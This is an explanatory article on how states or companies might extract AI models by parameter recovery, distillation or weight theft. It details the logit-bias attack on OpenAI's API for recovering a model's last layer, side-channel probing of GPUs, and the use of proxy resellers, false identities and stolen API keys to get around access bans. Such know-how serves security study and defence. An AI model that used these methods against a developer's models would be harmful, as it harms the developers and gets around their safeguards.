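# State-Sponsored Extraction of AI Models: How It Would Work and What the Evidence Shows

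## What can be taken from an AI model, and who might take it

State-sponsored extraction of AI models occurs when a government, or someone acting on its behalf, takes an advanced AI model or its abilities. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their American developers sell access to as a service. In 2026 the developer Anthropic, and then the US government, accused Chinese AI companies of copying such models on an industrial scale. Most of what the accusers describe is customers, often using fraudulent accounts, sending an enormous number of questions to a model. News coverage tends to call this theft and espionage, which suggests that a hacker stole a file. Telling these acts apart requires knowing what a model consists of and what a paying customer can see.

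### Weights, APIs and tokens

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a vast store of other numbers, and predicts the text that should come next. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. The developer sets them during training by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research institute RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". They are stored in ordinary, though very large, computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on suitable hardware and retrain it to drop its restrictions. A developer has more than one set of weights to protect. The *Glossary* published by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, includes in its definition of weights the finished product of the main training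 run, the snapshots saved along the way and the later versions tuned for particular uses.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights and sell the model's answers through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the developer's machines run the model and return only the answer. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill before Congress, defines a "closed-source" model as one whose owner withholds the weights, sets the terms of use, and offers an interface through which customers cannot obtain, modify or host the model themselves. Developers sell access this way partly for security. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 OpenAI post as saying that API access keeps the weights and source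 code under control.

Developers count usage in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. By that estimate, each billion of the "billions of tokens" in US agencies' accusations is about 750 million words, or 7,500 books of 100,000 words.

Newer models write out their reasoning step by step (the chain of thought) before they answer. OpenAI keeps some of this text from customers, and Google says it typically summarises Gemini's reasoning before delivering it. Someone copying a model would want the hidden text because it records how the model reached its answer, which is more useful for training another model than the answer alone.

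### Three routes

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) writes a model as a function f_θ that turns an input x into an output y, where θ stands for the weights. This notation lets us state the difference between the routes precisely.

Parameter recovery is the attempt to work out θ, or part of it, from outside. The attacker chooses inputs, collects the outputs and uses both to calculate the parameters. Physical signals can also help. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, cites researchers who recovered simple networks from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but think that recovering key components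 can still be useful to an attacker.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights, θ. The copyist collects many pairs of x and f_θ(x), the questions and the teacher model's answers, and trains a student model to match those answers as closely as possible. The student has its own weights and may have quite a different design. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It objects to rivals distilling Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

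Weight theft means copying a model's weights, θ, directly from storage. It requires an intrusion into the developer's network, an insider, or physical access to the machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, lists 38 distinct ways to attempt it.

| Route | Access it needs | What the taker ends up with | What is still missing |
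|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery | Many answers through the API, or physical signals from the hardware | Facts about the design and some of the weights; much more for small, simple networks | For a large model, nearly all the weights |
| Distillation | Accounts, either the taker's own or a reseller's, and a great many answers | A separate model with some of the teacher's abilities | The original weights, and any ability that the answers did not convey |
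| Weight theft | The developer's network, staff or machines | The model itself, to run and alter at will | Machines to run it on, the training data, and most of the know-how for building the next one |

The table leaves out that distillation requires a model worth training and the computing power to train it. A distilled model can also look better than it is. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a White House memorandum of April 2026 warned of products that appear to match American models "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, which does not mean that they match them overall. Both theft and distillation can also produce a model without safeguards. A thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns that a distilled model may never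 learn to refuse them.

### What "model extraction" means, and to whom

"Extraction" works as a general term for all three routes, but specialists also use "model extraction" as a technical term and disagree on what it covers.

Cryptographers use "model extraction" to mean recovering a model's parameters. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used it this way in 2020, and the title of *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) shows that the usage is still current. NIST similarly defines a model extraction attack as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) applies the term to the use of legitimate access to gather material for training a new model, and treats "distillation attack" as another name for it. Zhao and colleagues include both meanings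 and add the recovery of training data and the theft of the hidden instructions that businesses write for their chatbots.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses the term "model extraction attack" inconsistently. It defines such an attack as querying a model without authorisation in order to build or improve another one, which is distillation. Yet its opening statement lists "model weights" and "model architectures" among the things that foreign entities acquire through these attacks. Nobody has a practical method of extracting a large model's full weights through an API, but the opening alone would lead readers to conclude that weights had been leaving American companies that way. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that otherwise views the bill favourably, objects that the definition is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service.

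Press coverage can also confuse distillation with breaking into networks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the April 2026 memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. It also said they had "jailbroken" models, meaning that they used prompts to bypass the models' restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the same memorandum as a report of foreign entities "cracking into the United States's networks". That wording suggests stolen files, but the passages the article quotes from the memorandum are about distillation.

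### Four kinds of taker

Security analysts call the most capable intruders advanced persistent threats, or APTs. NIST's glossary of security terms defines an APT as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several means of attack (cyber, physical, deception), pursues its aims over a long period, and adapts when the defender resists. None of the definitions NIST lists requires a government behind the group. Analysts usually do tie an APT to a state, but that is a separate judgement, called attribution, which they make with varying confidence. For example, Google's analysts describe the group APT42 as backed by the Iranian government and another group, UNC6418, as unattributed.

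A state hacking group works for an intelligence service or the armed forces, which assign its targets. A contractor is a private business that breaks into networks for a fee. It may have several clients and may also steal on its own account, so proof that it carried out a theft does not show who ordered it. A company acting for itself steals to improve its own product. Its home government may have encouraged the theft, known about it, or been unaware of it. An insider, such as an employee or a supplier's technician, misuses legitimate access.

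These categories overlap, because "insider" describes a person's position and the other three describe whose interests the act serves. An employee who spies for a state, for example, is both an insider and a state actor. Insiders also matter to attackers at every level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that specialists consulted about protecting design know-how rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five of RAND's tiers of attacker. This is expert opinion rather than a count of cases, but it fits an asset that consists of know-how.

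Legal labels can blur these differences. Under the House bill, any foreign company headquartered in China or Russia is an "entity of concern", regardless of who directs it. The bill separately requires the Secretary of State to determine whether government agencies gave such companies material assistance.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that a software firm abroad opens accounts with an American developer, buys a million answers of about a thousand tokens each, and trains its own model on the resulting billion tokens. This is distillation by a company. The firm gains a large body of text and an improved model, but not the developer's weights. Whether it has done anything wrong depends on the contract. The House bill does not count the practice as an attack if the developer's terms allow it, but does if the firm used false identities to get around a ban. If a state subsidized the firm,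 this would still be distillation, and the subsidy would not by itself show that the state ordered the purchase. If the firm had instead trained nothing and used the answers to sort its customers' e-mails, the purchase could look similar in the developer's records. The bill lets officials infer purpose from the volume, pattern, coordination and timing of the queries, which is sensible, though the inference will sometimes be wrong.

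If an intelligence officer takes a job at a foreign data centre under a false name and copies a model's weights onto a drive, that is weight theft by a state through an insider. With enough computing power, the officer's service can then run the model without the developer's knowledge and remove any restrictions it likes. A snapshot from halfway through training would give the service a weaker model than the one on sale. If a freelance criminal steals the weights and only later finds a government buyer, the state has obtained the weights but did not sponsor the theft.

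The last case is an engineer who resigns, takes a folder of design documents, and starts work for a competitor. This fits none of the three routes, because the engineer has taken what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, rather than weights or answers. These insights can be worth as much as the weights, or more. The RAND paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival who learns the methods behind such gains can apply them to every later model. Know-how is also harder to secure because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The engineer could have left without the folder and still remembered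 much of it. This case overlaps somewhat with weight theft, since a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques used to make it.

A headline about "stolen AI secrets" would suit all three cases.

### Questions to put to a report

Three questions sort most accounts of a stolen model: what was taken, by whom, and who says so on what evidence.

A report that something was taken from an AI model should say exactly what it was. Losing the model's weights, its answers or its design documents has different consequences, and "technology", "secrets" or "capabilities" could mean any of them. When a report refers to "model extraction", the method it describes usually shows what was taken. Accounts, prompts and resellers suggest distillation, while a breached network or a copied file suggests something else.

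The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names a country as the culprit, but the article reports that three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The title of the advisory from one of those agencies, the NSA, refers to "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies", which identifies the companies by location. Government awareness is a much weaker claim than government direction, and "likely" marks even the awareness as a judgement.

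The third question is the hardest for an outsider to answer, because nearly all the evidence belongs to interested parties. A developer's records of accounts, payments and prompts can show what someone asked for and may lead back to a company, but they seldom show who gave the instructions, and the developer has a commercial stake in the answer. An intelligence agency may know about the instructions but decline to publish how it knows. The accused have their own reasons for denial. Reports of having seen nothing need the same care. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models (the most advanced ones) by the APT groups it tracks during 2025, while private companies and researchers around the world had frequently tried to distil Google's own models. This is useful evidence from a well-placed observer, but it covers only the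 groups Google follows and the activity it could detect.

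## Working out a model's parameters from its answers or its hardware

Parameter recovery is a form of reverse engineering in which an attacker calculates a model's weights without access to the file that stores them. Researchers have recovered all the weights of very small models, but only one layer of commercial language models. A foreign state would face the same obstacles that kept them from recovering more.

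### Solving for small models

The simplest targets need only school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked several kinds of model, including logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will default. The model multiplies each of d facts about the case by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant β, and turns the total into a probability p:

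p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker can reverse this last step, since ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker chose the facts x and can see p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d weights and β. With d + 1 random questions, the attacker can almost always solve for all of them. If a model uses 20 facts about a borrower, the attacker would need 21 questions.

Tramèr's team tested its methods on Amazon and BigML, two online services that trained models for customers and answered queries with them. The team attacked models it had trained in its own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon, it produced an exact equivalent of one logistic regression with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and of another with 1,485 queries. The team could set up its equations because both services returned precise confidence values with each prediction. With only the predicted labels, it needed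 up to 100 times as many queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, notes that solving equations in this way also requires the attacker to know the model's design beforehand.

A neural network has many layers of such sums with a non-linear step between them, so the equations are no longer linear. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, date the extraction problem to 1991 and its prominence among cryptographers to the Crypto conference of 2020. Most attacks since then rely on the ReLU, a popular non-linear step that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As the input changes, the output of a ReLU network follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find these bends by changing the input in tiny steps, then use the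 location of each bend to work out the weights of the neuron that caused it, up to a scaling factor.

Newer papers relax some of the conditions. Chen's group recovered networks with a more complex non-linear step, including some that recognise handwritten digits, even when the attacker saw only the top few probability scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* removes the need for the attacker to know the network's design. The networks are still small, though, and some of the results depend on access that no outsider would have. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network, but their method had privileged access to the network's internal signals and the victim's parameters. With ordinary ReLUs, it recovered none of the neurons in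 that layer.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why this line of attack does not carry over to chatbots. Language models take tokens as input, and an attacker cannot change a token by tiny amounts, as these attacks require. The models also use non-linear steps other than the ReLU, and components that the attacks cannot handle, such as attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words of a text against each other). They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have extracted, and they return their scores with limited precision.

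### The last layer of a large model

Carlini's team started from the other end of the network. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text so far. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, h. The last layer is a table of weights W with one row for each token and one column for each hidden number, and the scores z for a prompt p are

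z = W · g(p)

where g(p) is the hidden state. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimension of the open LLaMA models runs from 4,096 to 8,192. A model of this kind makes its 100,000 scores out of a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently of one another.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and three prompts put it into the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

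| Token | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. The third is exactly twice the first minus the second, and every further answer will also be a combination of the first two. From the scores for A and B in a new answer, the attacker could calculate the other three. There are only two independent answers, so the hidden dimension is two. The table of collected answers is Q = W·H, where H holds the hidden states, and the rank of Q (the number of independent columns) cannot exceed the hidden dimension, h. With more than h sufficiently varied prompts, the rank equals h.

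The first two columns also give the attacker the last layer, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. This is because each column is W multiplied by a hidden state that the attacker does not know. A different model, whose last layer had the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 0), and whose hidden states for the first two prompts were (1, 0) and (0, 1), would give identical answers.

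Real scores contain rounding errors, so the researchers looked for the point at which additional independent components suddenly shrink to almost nothing. They tested the method on six open models whose number of dimensions is public. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true number. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the estimate was 757 because the model effectively uses only that many.

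Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model derives from its scores) for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus, called the logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. By boosting four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fifth, the researchers could reconstruct the list of scores for the whole vocabulary.

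The team ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Finding the hidden dimension cost $1 for ada (1,024) and $2 for babbage (2,048), and extracting the last layer cost $4 and $12. Finding the hidden dimensions of two gpt-3.5-turbo models cost $200 and $800. The team did not extract the last layers of those two models, in order to protect them, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the recovered dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same leak and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 in queries.

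OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because Carlini and colleagues had a slower version that needed only the logit bias. Providers have since removed much of the access the attack relied on. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that OpenAI was then the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, for a handful of models and through workarounds.

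### How much of the model this is

Developers of frontier models rarely publish the models' dimensions, so the figures here are assumed. A model with a trillion parameters, a hidden dimension of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 12,288 × 100,000 weights in its last layer, or about 1.23 billion, which is 0.12% of the total. The attack does not fully recover even this layer, because the matrix G, which has 12,288 × 12,288 entries (about 151 million), remains unknown. The other 99.88% of the weights are in earlier layers. Carlini's team saw "no obvious methodology" for reaching them, because non-linear steps separate one layer from the next.

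A rival who learns the hidden dimension gets a rough idea of the model's total size, because the two are often correlated. But the team saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

The 2025 paper by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta shows how to recover more of that same layer. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere, so the scores lie on a many-dimensional ellipse, and an attacker who can work out the ellipse learns much of what G left unknown. The researchers did this for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. The number of answers needed rises with the square of the hidden dimension, the cost of collecting them with slightly more than the cube, and the computing time for fitting the ellipse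 with the sixth power. Doubling the dimension therefore multiplies the computing time by 64. They estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse of that last model would take thousands of years on their equipment, by an extrapolation they call rough. A dimension of 12,288 would take about eleven times as long.

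A state could pay $16 million and use far more computing power than a university, but it would still get only a better copy of the last layer.

Attention, one of the components that the older attacks could not handle, is easy to solve in isolation. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single attention unit, or head, exactly with a number of queries proportional to the square of its width. Inputs one item long reveal one set of parameters directly, and inputs two items long reduce the rest to the same kind of equation that Tramèr's team solved. The proof assumes that the attacker can feed in any list of numbers and read a number back, whereas a chatbot accepts only tokens and passes them through many layers. Commercial models also use many heads side by side, and the paper shows that different parameters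 for several heads can produce exactly the same behaviour, so an attacker cannot always determine from queries which set is the true one. Any set that gave the right answers would be enough for a thief, but this ambiguity means that the proof does not extend to such models without further assumptions.

### Measuring the chip

A chip's power use and electromagnetic signal vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. Cryptographers have used such side channels since the 1990s to read secret keys from smart cards, and the method for weights is much the same. A chip computes each sum in a neural network step by step, adding one product of weight and input at a time. The attacker knows the input, tries possible values for the weight, and predicts how many bits in the chip's memory each value would flip at that step. After doing this for many inputs, the attacker keeps the value whose predictions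 best match the recorded signal, uses it to update the running sum, and moves on to the next weight.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered some of a neural network's parameters from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which are used in devices such as cameras and robots. Their attacker knows the network's architecture, practises on an identical board, and can open the target device and hold a probe over the chip. The network was a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition model with millions of parameters. They recovered 9,564 of these on the older board and 316 on the newer one. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack required around 15 million traces (recordings of the signal), taken over ten days. After that, each weight on the older board took about six minutes to compute.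 At this rate, one machine would need 57 years to compute five million weights, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

The BarraCUDA team thought that extracting the whole network was beyond its own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. It also expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which three of the team's members co-wrote, makes this look too optimistic. It simulates an attacker who reads the leaking signal without any noise, which no real probe could do, and who wants only a copy that performs about as well as the original. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to break AES, a standard cipher, but 5,000 for an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an eleven-layer one. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough.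 The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth, partly because a network discards information as it processes an input, so the numbers in its deep layers vary less and are less useful for telling guesses apart. Rounding also contributes, because different weights can produce the same rounded sum. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

These results are for image networks small enough to fit on a phone. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) came closest to a side-channel attack on a chatbot. They placed an antenna 100 cm from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with a sheet of glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They assumed that they already knew the first seven weights in each of three tables and tried to find the eighth. After two million traces, the true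 value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one table, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. *Kraken* says that exploiting the leak is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it. It describes an open model that a company has adjusted as a more realistic target, because if the company changed only a small subset of the weights, an attacker needs only that subset.

Some hardware attacks target a model's design instead. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on protecting Edge TPU chips, cites *TPUXtract* (2025), a framework for extracting hyperparameters, which are choices a developer makes before training, such as the number and size of layers. According to Carlini's team, earlier researchers had shown that a program on the same server as a language model can recover the sizes of all the model's hidden layers. These details would save a competitor some experiments, but the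 competitor would still have to train the model.

### Phones and captured drones

Side channels matter most when the attacker owns the device. A developer that builds a model into a phone app sends the weights to every customer, and a customer with some technical skill can copy them if the file is unencrypted. This is weight theft rather than parameter recovery, because the customer doesn't have to calculate anything. Probing the device is worthwhile only when encryption or a locked chip keeps its owner from reading the file.

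The same applies to weapons. The BarraCUDA and Qaiss papers both name drones among the devices that put valuable models in other people's hands, and an army that captures a drone can study it for as long as it likes. If it captures several of the same type, it also has the spares to practise on that the BarraCUDA method requires. But none of these hardware studies reports recovering a military model. They used civilian networks, on commercial hardware or in simulations, so they don't show whether any army has extracted a model from a captured weapon. An army that did so would also learn little about the large language models at issue in the dispute between American and Chinese companies. A network that recognises vehicles from the air may be small enough to run on a board like the Jetson, and its value to an enemy is in learning how to fool it.

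### Could anyone rebuild a frontier model this way?

No method in this published research could rebuild a frontier model's weights from outside. A state could pay for more queries and computing time than the academics who did this work, but there is no known procedure for recovering the layers before the last one with only API access. An attacker using probes would have to get them onto the chips inside the developer's data centre and keep them there. The target would also be vastly larger than ResNet-18, on which a simulated attacker failed even with perfect measurements. An attacker with that kind of access would do better to look for the weight file.

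An intelligence agency might know more than has been published, since governments have kept advances in code-breaking secret before. Any such advance would need to be large, though, and the agency would have little reason to seek it if a useful imitation was enough. Carlini's team itself asked whether its attack was any more of a threat than distillation, which ordinary access to a model already allows.

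## Copying a model's abilities by distillation

Like parameter recovery, distillation starts from a model's answers, but it uses them to train another model, called the student. In experiments since 2023, students have improved greatly in particular skills but much less in general ability. The results have also depended a good deal on how capable the student was before training.

### From questions to a trained student

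Someone copying a model first chooses which ability to copy, because one skill is much easier to copy than the whole model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried both with ChatGPT. To copy one skill, answering factual questions, they started with ten example questions and answers and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more like them. To imitate ChatGPT broadly, they needed far more varied tasks, so they collected conversations that users had posted online. These gave them tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers without sending any requests to OpenAI's API.

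The copyist then collects the answers and discards the less useful ones. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini model answer each one. They saved both its answers and its reasoning, which Google's API still returned at the time. They threw out failed requests, badly formatted questions, and most of the questions that open models could already answer. They ended up with 1,000 questions across 50 subjects. They kept wrong answers because they wanted the student to learn how Gemini reasons. They graded the answers with another model, which marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 correct.

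Next, the copyist fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on the new examples. For s1, this took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The copyist then tests the student on questions outside the training data to find weaknesses, and collects more answers from the teacher.

### Learning from text alone

In the usual campaign the copyist has only a question x and the teacher's answer, a string of tokens y₁, y₂ … yₙ. The student, whose weights are φ, reads the question and the answer so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability S_φ of coming next. Training adjusts φ to lower the sum

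L_text = − Σₜ ln S_φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the student gave high probabilities to the tokens that the teacher actually wrote. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), a paper on defences, assumes that an attacker trains a student in this way.

In classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student also learns from the probabilities T that the teacher gave to the tokens it did not write:

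L_classic = − Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · ln S_φ(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher has written "The road was closed because of" and gives "snow" a probability of 60%, "ice" 30% and "floods" 10% as the next word. If it then writes "snow", a student trained on the text gets only that word, which pushes it towards giving "snow" 100%. A student trained on the full probabilities gets 60, 30 and 10 as its target from this single example.

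The text-only student can make up for this by training on many answers. If the API samples each token from the teacher's probabilities, the teacher will write "snow" in about 60 of every 100 such answers, and the average of L_text over many answers approaches L_classic. Commercial APIs return few probabilities or none, so a rival has to buy a lot of text instead.

### Reasoning, grades and exercises

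A rival might use a teacher model for more than its answers. Anthropic described three other uses in February 2026, when it accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

A copyist can have the teacher model write out its reasoning, which teaches the student model more than a bare answer does. If the developer hides that reasoning, the copyist can ask the teacher to explain a finished answer. The explanation may not match how the teacher reached the answer, but it can still help train the student.

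The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A simple program can check the answer to a sum, but grading an essay or a piece of advice takes a more capable judge. Anthropic saw requests in which Claude scored answers against a list of criteria, and those scores could then serve as the reward in training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as improving a rival model without distillation, because the student trains on its own text. It still counts as distillation in the broad sense used here, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

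The third use is to generate exercises for reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes buyers who wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks. An exercise might be a faulty program with tests that a repaired version must pass. The copyist pays for each exercise once and can reuse it indefinitely. With 50,000 exercises and 100 attempts at each, a student gets five million practice attempts, which the tests grade without further requests to the teacher. The number of exchanges in a campaign is therefore a poor measure of how much training it supported.

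### The price of a large campaign

Suppose a company buys 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. The total is 20 billion tokens, about 133 times the largest amount of text that Gudibande's team used. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $300,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions.

Training on the answers would not cost much either. Muennighoff's team needed 394 hours of H100 time to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter student on all 59,000 of its examples. At that rate, ten million examples of similar length would take about 67,000 hours, or a little under three days on 1,000 chips. An AI company could easily afford both the answers and the training, but these costs don't include developing the student before fine-tuning.

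Getting access is harder than paying for it. To collect its 10 million answers within 100 days, the company needs 100,000 a day. If the developer limits each account to 1,000 a day (another invented figure), the company needs 100 accounts. A large customer can often negotiate a higher limit, but a rival would have to identify itself to do so, and the terms of service usually forbid using the answers to copy the model.

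Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's answers has to go through an intermediary. The US agencies' advisory of September 2026, as quoted by the Californian television station KEYT, describes "a gray market of proxies known as 'transfer stations'". These resellers spread their customers' requests over many accounts, so the service continues if the developer closes one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Some keep copies of their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them, which lets other companies train on Claude's answers without sending it any requests.

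Resellers also have customers who aren't distilling models. Anthropic found that the operator of a network of fake dating apps used the same kind of service to run its chatbots. Traffic from a reseller is therefore weak evidence of distillation unless the content of the requests also suggests distillation.

### What students gained in experiments

In the first careful test, Gudibande's team trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers who compared the answers without knowing their source rated about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students trained on broad data did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. Training them on more of this data did not improve their results.

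The researchers concluded that the raters had responded to style. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters missed the mistakes in them. One student, asked to compare two machine-learning methods, followed ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. The students trained only on factual questions did much better on such questions and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger base model improved broad ability far more than adding imitation data did.

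These students were small by today's standards and learned from ordinary conversations. Muennighoff's team used a stronger student, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained it on worked examples of hard problems. The table gives the student's scores as percentages on three tests: AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems; MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions at doctoral level. For comparison, the last row shows a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model, R1.

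| Student | Teacher's answers used in training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| The same, with randomly chosen examples | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| The same, with carefully chosen examples | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| The same, with every example | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

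Training on the thousand carefully chosen examples raised the student from 8 correct AIME answers to 15. Making it continue reasoning when it was about to stop raised its score to 17, one short of Gemini's 18. Using 59 times as many examples raised the 15 only to 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and that the examples only activated this ability. If so, their result is more consistent with the older one than it seems, because in both cases the base model largely determined what the student could do.

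DeepSeek's model shows that more data may still be worth having, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data because R1 was also a stronger teacher than the Gemini model, scoring 79.8 on AIME against 60.0.

The gains are much smaller when the student is small. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) also used 1,000 examples, but with a student of 1.5 billion parameters. When a teacher with 8 billion parameters supplied its reasoning, the student's score rose from 67.25 to 69.75 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 32.6 to 36.8 on MATH500. A teacher with 70 billion parameters that supplied answers without reasoning raised the MATH500 score only to 34.0. This fits the idea that copying a teacher's reasoning helps a student more than copying its answers, though the gap is just 14 questions and the teachers differed in other ways.

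*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found that student models with under a billion parameters could learn style, structure and some kinds of labelling. Results varied so much between training runs with different random starting points that the study recommends more than three runs. It gives the students' limited capacity as one plausible reason why they stopped improving. The other is that they learned from a model that was itself distilled, and the study does not separate the two.

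A serious competitor would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri's team trained a range of models on the same mathematics questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning produced better results in almost every case. The team also trained models of up to three billion parameters with distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which worked better than either method alone.

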